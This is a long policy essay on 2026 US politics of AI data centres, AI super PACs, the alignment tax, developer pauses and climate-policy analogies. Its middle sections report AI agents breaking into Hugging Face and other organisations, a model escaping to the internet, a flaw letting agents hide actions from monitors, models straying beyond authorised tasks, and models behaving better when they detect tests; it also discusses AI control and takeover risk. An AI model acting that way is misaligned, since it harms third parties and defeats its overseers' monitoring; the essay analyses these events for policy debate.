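Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that, from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in US states where demand grew faster. But spare capacity then ran short in the region managed by PJM, a grid operator whose territory stretches from New Jersey to Illinois and includes Ohio. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. PJM's independent monitor calculated that data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for the year from June 2025. Spread evenly over all the electricity the region uses, that is a little over 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $10 a month for a typical household.

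No bill lists this as a separate charge, so it is harder to trace than Canada's carbon charge was. Bills also rose for other reasons, such as the cost of replacing old lines. But people could see the data centre and their higher bills, and campaigners told them that the data centre had caused the increase. Some blamed data centres for far more than $10 a month. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) quotes one respondent who said that local water and electricity prices had more than doubled since a data centre opened.

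Residents also worry about the water used for cooling, the noise of fans and generators, and the land the buildings take up (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In return, a town can gain construction work, some permanent jobs and property tax revenue. But many states offer developers tax breaks, which reduce that gain and make the higher bills seem less fair.

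Olson's problem of large groups is much milder here. The people who live near a proposed data centre are few, know one another and have a lot at stake, and they can sometimes stop the project with a single local vote.

### Why seven in ten objected

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of American adults surveyed in March 2026 opposed a local AI data centre, including 48% who strongly opposed one. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

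A survey at about the same time found only 49% opposed, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed the idea, which probably explains most of the gap. When the centre repeated the question in June and July, opposition had risen to 61%. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed, and adults under 30 were more opposed than those over 65.

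Complaints about data centres were more often about resource use or the environment than about electricity bills. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the resources that data centres consume, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned economic harm of any kind, including higher bills. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo describes, 28% of respondents gave environmental reasons, 15% quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or its makers and 10% utility costs.

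Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, said in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time". Perhaps people raised the cost of living first, and data centres were an easy explanation for it.

### Forty local votes out of forty-one

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. Opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped developers or expressed support. *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (IBTimes Australia) cites a report that more than 30 restrictions passed, but that total may include some of the 13 defeated measures.

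The 27 measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% voted to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. In Perry, Ohio, 87% approved a milder rule that requires developers who want certain tax breaks to offer financial guarantees, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

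Technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group that Mother Jones cites. That estimate comes from one side, but even a much smaller advantage would be striking, since opponents of Washington State's 2018 carbon fee won after outspending its supporters two to one. Unlike a data centre ban, which adds nothing to anyone's bill, the carbon fee would have raised the price of petrol.

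The bans may still cost towns money. Ohio's Chamber of Commerce says restrictions will deprive them of investment, jobs and tax revenue. Voters knew about at least part of this, because more people told CBS News earlier in the year that data centres would be good for local tax revenue than said they would be bad for it. But voters usually find it easier to turn down a possible gain, as they did here, than to accept a new charge. A town that refuses a data centre also gets all the benefit of keeping its quiet and its water, while AI users everywhere share the burden of the delay.

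More than half of the measures began with citizens rather than officials, so the votes tended to take place where opponents were already organised. The national polls suggest that many other towns would have voted the same way, but by smaller margins.

### How much did the issue weigh?

Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres during the general election, almost all of them negative, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact reported by IBTimes Australia. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) says Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Husted had sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades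 that data centres need, but it failed, and he lost his seat.

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Two-thirds of voters in the same poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports.

The Republican polling firm Cygnal got a very different result. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The two results are compatible if NBC's voters could call several issues crucial while Cygnal's had to name the main one. AI would then have mattered somewhat to most voters but been the deciding issue for very few. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies and data centres among the industries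 they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### Two networks of super PACs

AI money entered the election mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The two dominant networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and has support from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its millions to an affiliated nonprofit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

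The totals and results below come from NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |
| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The two totals in the table add up to $117 million, but Stan cites a tracker that puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Some of the difference is spending outside those races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's election for governor.

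The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where the candidates included Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. According to Sledge's tally of election filings, the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence that voters wanted lighter regulation.

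Leading the Future may have wanted to show other legislators that writing such a law could end their careers, but its victory also lost it funding. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the super PAC's funders, said in October that he would not give again.

### Did the AI industry lose?

Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future mostly endorsed candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate (85%, compared with 59% for Public First) is weaker evidence against his claim than it seems. If 40 of its 48 candidates had each had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight an even chance, it could have expected 42 victories without influencing any votes.

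Carson's side can cite South Carolina, where Leading the Future spent more than it did on any other competitive general election race. It supported the Republican senator Darline Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. NDTV Profit put the network's spending on her at $4.1 million, while Stan put it at $4.8 million.

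Newsweek rated members of Congress on their attitudes to AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost were "boosters". This means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculates that crypto and AI super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races. This is the most dramatic figure about money, but it is also weak evidence about AI, because more than $64 million of it was cryptocurrency money spent to help Husted in Ohio.

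Republicans were also losing for reasons unrelated to AI. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump in which inflation and the economy greatly hurt his party. Democrats gained at least 262 seats in state legislatures, many in places where data centres were not a prominent issue. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a local data centre but still voted Republican.

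The survey in Talking Points Memo suggests that data centres had some effect on voting. Opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats for Congress, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. This could mean the issue won Democrats votes, or that people who had already turned against Trump also turned against a technology he promoted. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, halted new permits for data centres before the election but still lost.

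The industry's change of tactics makes the results still harder to interpret. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge, who attributes this to public anger. Leading the Future said instead that spending has more effect in primaries, where candidates are less well known and still forming their views on AI. Both explanations could be true, but a group that expected its support to be popular would have had little reason to avoid the races that decided control of Congress.

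The local measures are much better evidence that the industry lost, because they were about data centres and little else. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democrats and Republicans voted in the places that passed restrictions.

### Opposition to data centres and fear of AI

Voters who oppose local data centres may not be allies for people who campaign against AI risk. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, but the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country did not grow, and the share who wanted more regulation stayed at about two-thirds. If fear of AI had caused the rise, these figures would probably have risen too.

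Only 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who never used it. But heavy users were almost as likely as non-users to oppose a local data centre (60% compared with 64%).

The exit polls show a closer connection between opposition to data centres and worry about AI. According to CBS News, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, thought voters were angrier about losing control over their lives than about any particular effect of AI. That concern is closer to the worries of AI safety campaigners than complaints about water are, but it is not a demand to test models before release.

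The proposed remedies also differ. Amy Acton, the Democrat elected governor of Ohio, wants a "conditional moratorium" that would require data centre companies to pay all utility costs and hire union labour. A company that met those conditions could train any model it liked. A town's ban only moves the computers elsewhere, much as factories might have moved to countries outside the Montreal Protocol.

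Restrictions across many states could slow AI development as a side effect. Goldman Sachs has warned that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity, according to IBTimes Australia. A delay would give safety researchers more time, but developers could still train dangerous models in existing centres or build new centres abroad.

Groups with different aims can still pass a law together, as environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal did in 1977. But AI safety campaigners' new allies could get what they want without any safety rules. If technology companies paid for their own power and water and built data centres far from towns, much of the opposition might disappear.

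### After the election

The new Congress does not meet until January 2027. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that leading Democrats plan to use their majorities to investigate technology companies and demand documents from them. Passing new laws will be harder, because a minority of senators can block a bill by filibuster, and the industry only has to win over that minority. But politicians who receive the industry's help do not always take its side. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future helped in Florida's election for governor, came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

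State governments can act sooner. New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres by the summer, although the advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, has promised a full moratorium and an end to the industry's tax breaks. She and Acton take office in January. Campaigners in Ohio are collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment to ban large data centres.

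Projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects them from later restrictions. Their owners may also be able to charge higher rents because fewer competitors can build, so some data centre companies may come to see advantages in the new rules, as DuPont did with limits on CFCs. Investors did not see these advantages at first, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell by about 9% the day after the election.

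## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: the cost of pausing and of safer systems

Data centre bans don't make AI models safer. California law imposed some modest duties on developers, but in 2026 they otherwise still decided for themselves how much money, time and performance to give up for safety.

The alignment tax is what a company gives up to make its AI system safe. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two limits, with the actual tax expected to fall somewhere between them. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to release the unsafe version. If it is at its maximum, making the system safe destroys everything useful about it, so the only choice is between an unsafe system and none.

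The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting companies to pay the alignment tax and reducing it. According to the EA Forum, getting companies to pay could mean persuading them individually or helping a group of them act together. The tax can be reduced by making existing kinds of AI easier to align, or by putting more effort into kinds that are already easier to align. Climate policy has tried both approaches. A carbon tax makes people pay for cleaner energy, and solar subsidies helped make it cheap.

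### When a company will pay

A company that cares only about profit will choose the safer system if the extra cost is smaller than the losses, legal liability and lost customers it expects to avoid.

Suppose a developer can release a new model now or spend three months making it safer. The work costs $100 million, and the delay costs another $100 million in profit. The work would cut the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 1%, and an accident would cost the company $6 billion in damages, repairs and lost customers. Reducing the risk by four percentage points is therefore worth $240 million, which is more than the $200 million total cost, so the company waits.

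Now suppose a rival is about to release a similar model. If the developer waits, some customers will sign up with the rival and stay there, which costs the developer another $150 million. That brings the cost of waiting to $350 million, more than it saves, so the developer releases its model at once. The rival may make the same calculation. If a law made both of them wait, neither would lose customers to the other, and waiting would be worthwhile again.

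An accident might also do $20 billion of damage to people who cannot recover it from the company. When their losses are included, the safety work prevents about $1 billion of expected harm and is worth doing even with a rival in the market. If courts made the company pay for a fifth of that damage, its own expected saving would rise to $400 million and it would wait without any new law. But liability only works up to a point, because no court can collect more than a company owns, and nobody would be left to sue after an accident that killed everyone.

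Real companies worry about these losses. When Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares in October 2026, it mentioned possible lawsuits over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation of them all, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but less reward for being careful alone, since it can suffer for another's accident.

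### What safeguards have cost so far

Early measurements suggested that the alignment tax was small. In 2022, OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to follow instructions by having people rate its answers. This took less than 2% of the computing power of the original training, and people preferred answers from a much smaller model trained this way to answers from the full-sized original. Performance fell on some standard tests, but OpenAI mostly fixed this by mixing in some of the original training. Customers wanted a model that followed instructions, so the commercial benefit of this kind of safety covered its cost.

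Safeguards against misuse are different because they block some customers' requests. In 2025, Anthropic tested a system of separate AI models that screen questions and answers for help with making weapons. In a large set of attempts to trick the main model, the screening cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a redesigned version added about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. For a service that costs $1 billion a year to run without screening, the first version would add $237 million and the redesigned one about $10 million. This is an example of Christiano's second approach, although the figures are Anthropic's own.

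Other methods have reduced accuracy more. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues took an open model that reasons step by step and trained it to refuse harmful requests. Training it on short, flat refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered its accuracy on reasoning tests by about 31 percentage points. Training it on refusals that included reasoning lowered accuracy by about seven points but left many of the harmful answers. A large developer can probably do better than these fairly simple methods, so the study is better evidence that the choice of method matters than that making a model safer greatly reduces its accuracy.

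The leading companies now seem to lose more from delay than from anything else. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 because it was so good at hacking. The sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

None of these figures measures what it would cost to make a system safe if it were capable enough to deceive its testers. That cost depends on whether anyone knows how to make such a system safe.

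### Is there a known solution?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, used to think AI safety needed some deep new insight. He now thinks researchers know "a list of 40 things" that would probably remove much of the risk, none of which seems very hard. Dahlgren quotes him in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* to argue that AI safety, like climate change, mainly lacks political will. Dahlgren also reports that Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40%. The two views are consistent if Shlegeris doubts that companies will do what is on the list.

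The security failures of 2026 give this view some support, because many were ordinary engineering mistakes, which companies know how to fix once they look for them. In September, an OpenAI research model got onto the internet through a configuration error. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood, which evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues of its own.

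Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this kind of competence is not enough. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to escape human control. The methods must then work the first time on a system that could escape, because nobody would be able to correct a failure.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, illustrates both positions. In 2025 they trained two OpenAI models to follow rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. In tests, the rate of such behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made them behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside the tests.

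Amodei (2026) takes a position close to Shlegeris's in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices and that the right choices can make it "very small". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes that Amodei himself sees limits in today's methods for looking inside a model, and that powerful models may evade tests.

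The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Redwood specialises in what it calls AI control, preventing a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. For example, a weaker but more trusted model can check a stronger one's work and pass anything suspicious to a person. This could work well on systems near today's level, but the checker cannot tell whether a much more capable model's work is harmful if it cannot understand that work. Researchers therefore have something like a known solution for current systems, but none they agree on for much more capable ones. A legislature could require companies to follow a list of 40 measures much more easily than it could write a rule for deciding when a superhuman system was safe to build.

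### Who paid for the pauses

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported, it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy follows the reasoning in the example above, in which it made sense for the company to wait only when no rival was about to overtake it.

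Both companies still held models back during the year.

| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | About four months | The model's skill at hacking |
| August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks | Its agents had attacked another company |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk parts of its training | Several weeks | Its models had broken into outside organisations during tests |
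| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had reached the internet |
| October | OpenAI | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard |

OpenAI paused in August because in July a large group of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The September pause lasted from the 20th until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI used it to cut off internet access and have its own agents try to break out, so that it could find and fix the gaps. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits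 Times.

Most of these pauses followed an incident or a bad test result, when releasing or training a model had become riskier for the company itself. They also cost less than halting the business would have. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company could still sell GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November.

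Anthropic's latest delay is the best evidence that a company will pay without being forced to, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. By a rough estimate, if the next model would raise revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost nearly $800 million in sales, which is less than 1% of the $131 billion the company had on hand before it listed its shares.

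The true cost may be lower. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing, which will make up some of the lost time. However, Amodei said he would extend the delay if safeguards were not ready by January. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day he announced the delay. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors saw no real cost, but acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

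Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew when training was supposed to start. But the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing that it had put off training a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there could have got it into legal trouble. It is less clear how much the delay slows Anthropic down, since ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's claim in November that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

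### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should slow down, and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which could leave safety research behind. The attack on Hugging Face had also persuaded him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That figure is a forecast by someone who runs one of the companies involved.

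People had called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks it would have achieved little then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each developer would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
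- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. The other steps need rivals or governments to agree, and companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. Amodei therefore wants limited legal exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call within days. Employees of the leading developers have published an open letter on the pace of frontier AI development. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. His example shows that a company can act alone. But a company that cares about profit will do so only while the delay costs it less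 than it saves, and the delay costs more when the company has a close rival.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Amodei's plan is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down. Stopping is the consistent conclusion if no method is known for controlling much more capable systems, because the tax on such systems is then at or near its upper limit. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes safe development is possible, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

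### Two weeks alone or three months by law

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström was nearly speechless at how short this wait is. Even if AI went through six more generations before reaching a dangerous level, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

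According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He would therefore accept a wait four to six times as long if his rivals had to wait too. DuPont preferred a treaty on CFCs to a purely American law for much the same reason.

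Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models they consider too dangerous, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. California's vetoed bill would have banned the release of such models but not their training. Diario TI reports that Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies and let states add stricter rules. UA.News reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become.

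Critics may suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for regulation that protects them from competition. Mowshowitz instead reads Anthropic's share filing as showing that the company will host evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will not slow down much unless the whole industry does. He also reads it as showing that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to build better AI. On that reading, slowing AI development depends more on a binding rule than on any company's good intentions.

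### Losing the lead to China

President Trump rejected slowing down. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he dismissed the possibility of AI taking over the world and said that the United States could not let China take the lead. If he is right that AI won't take over, a slowdown sacrifices a lot for little benefit.

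A country that pauses alone can lose its lead to another country, just as a company can lose customers to a rival, but no government can make both countries wait. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if every American company did the same. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of it, and probably more, if China did not slow down as well.

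Amodei says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. That can be true only if China also slows down or something else holds it back about as much. He therefore wants to keep restrictions on exports of advanced chips and limit China's remote use of data centres abroad, while negotiating with Beijing about safety. He also admits that an authoritarian government might secretly break an agreement. In September the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful in an emergency but does not limit what either country builds.

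Competition with China is a much better argument against delaying a system that its builders can control than against delaying one they cannot. If an American company lost control of a powerful system, a six-month lead over China would not help the United States. People therefore disagree about how much to sacrifice for safety partly because they disagree about whether control is the main problem.

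### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

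Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of oversight in the accord. Companies agree to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results. These steps are fairly cheap for companies of this size. The accord doesn't require anyone to delay a model. Trump called it "morally binding", since nobody can enforce it.

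Zuckerberg, who had seen no need for a common slowdown, supported the audits and controls at the signing, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Rivals can more easily agree to a small burden that they all take on at once. But with no penalty for breaking the agreement, each company still has the same reason to skimp on safety if it falls behind. The Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, but a promise this short and general would be hard to enforce.

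Officials and the companies met again on 3 December to set deadlines. By the end of 2026, each company is supposed to have an outside auditor and to announce how it will stop its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees should also have met by then. Illinois will not require outside audits until 2028, so the accord could produce them sooner than any state law.

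The White House has also considered giving the accord legal force, Open Magazine reports. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is due around the beginning of February, just after the companies' deadline.

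## Disputes over what climate politics teaches about AI

People who want AI developers to do more than sign voluntary accords often look to climate politics, because climate campaigners have spent more than 30 years trying to turn warnings into binding rules. They disagree about what those campaigners got wrong and whether AI is similar enough to climate change for the lessons to apply.

### Which problem is harder?

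*Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems* (Ojanen, 2025) compares climate change and AI on eight attributes that affect how hard a problem is to govern. It concludes that climate change may be the harder one because it involves a clearer conflict between generations. People who cut emissions today pay for benefits that go largely to their descendants. By contrast, Shulman and Thornley argue that spending much more to prevent global catastrophes would be worthwhile even if governments counted only the benefits to people already alive.

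The table goes through the eight attributes. Its entries are a rough comparison, not Ojanen's own scores.

| Attribute | Climate change | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific certainty | Firm agreement on the cause | Experts disagree widely |
| Where the harm falls | Worldwide, but unevenly | Worldwide |
| When it falls | Over decades and centuries | Possibly within years |
| Linearity | Mostly gradual, with some tipping points | Possibly sudden |
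| Path dependence | Carbon dioxide and power plants last for decades or more | People might never regain control |
| Accountability | Billions of emitters | A handful of leading developers |
| Capacity to address it | Most of the technology exists | No agreed method for much more capable systems |
| Costs | Trillions of dollars of investment | Little direct spending, but perhaps long delays to useful products |

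AI looks worse than climate change on certainty, timing and available solutions, and better on accountability and direct spending, so the overall comparison depends on which attributes matter most. Critics of Ojanen's conclusion think speed should count for more. A 2026 article in Resources, an American magazine on environmental policy, calls AI "climate change on steroids" because some experts expect catastrophic risks within several years. Even if a society agreed on a response, it might not have time to carry it out.

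There is also reason to doubt that conflict between generations is the main obstacle. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters gave politicians no detectable credit for spending on disaster preparedness, although it more than repaid its cost within a few years. If voters do not reward prevention that benefits them so soon, nearer dangers will not necessarily be easier to govern.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, suggests that AI might be easier to address than climate change because only a few companies and countries matter. But it also points out that people claim AI could cure cancer, which nobody claimed of fossil fuels. Such possible benefits make restraint harder to defend. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, predicts that the dollar cost of AI safety will be trivial compared with the cost of rebuilding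 the world's energy system. That is probably true of research and testing, but a long delay to a useful medicine could cost far more.

### Does scientific agreement have to come first?

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Carl Shulman said that climate scientists took decades to reach a firm consensus, which led to increasing action, though less than he would like. He drew the lesson that overwhelming evidence can change most people's minds, but works less well on people whose politics or income gives them a reason to ignore it.

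Shulman thinks slowing AI development would require little sacrifice when it mattered most. If AI began improving itself so quickly that the world faced enormous technological change within a few months, stretching that period to two or three years to prevent a 10% risk of disaster would be clearly worthwhile. Only competition would give anyone a reason to hurry. The danger is that governments may not realise the risk is real.

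He therefore puts great value on early experiments, such as one that reveals a model planning to seize power if it gets the chance. Evidence like that would make each government worry more about AI and expect its rivals, who could see the same evidence, to be more willing to cooperate.

Shulman was encouraged that the AI industry had not simply denied the problem. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had just left Google to speak freely about the danger. But Yann LeCun, another founder, dismissed it. Shulman warned that officials who cared only about outpacing foreign rivals could choose to listen to LeCun.

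The ozone case partly supports Shulman. Governments agreed to halve CFC use in 1987, while scientists still disputed the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, but they agreed to end CFC use only after the 1988 panel had largely settled the question. Climate politics shows that scientific agreement is not enough, since it does not settle who should pay to reduce the risk. Canada and the United States both reversed major climate policies in 2025, long after the scientific dispute was over.

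In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was striking evidence of AI's risks and helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down. But according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, shock soon gave way to the argument that the testers had deliberately switched the guardrails off, and then news coverage turned to other subjects. President Trump continued to dismiss the possibility of an AI takeover.

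More decisive evidence may be hard to get. Shulman told Patel that developers reward models for appearing honest and cannot safely test what a model would do with a real opportunity to take over the world. OpenAI and Apollo Research encountered a similar difficulty in 2025, when the models they tested behaved better if they recognised a test. Good results could also mislead governments. Shulman expects people to treat a 1% or 0.1% risk as zero, so some governments might stop being careful while the remaining danger was still worth paying to reduce.

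The article in Resources draws on the economist Martin Weitzman to argue that governments should not wait for certainty. Weitzman held that even a small chance of climate catastrophe could justify strong policies. But he was describing what governments should do, while Shulman was predicting what they will do.

### Experts or the public?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) urged people who feared AI to consider trying to slow it down. Readers then argued online about who stood in the way of a slowdown. Some thought much of the public already feared AI and would support one, though they admitted relying on conversations with people such as Uber drivers.

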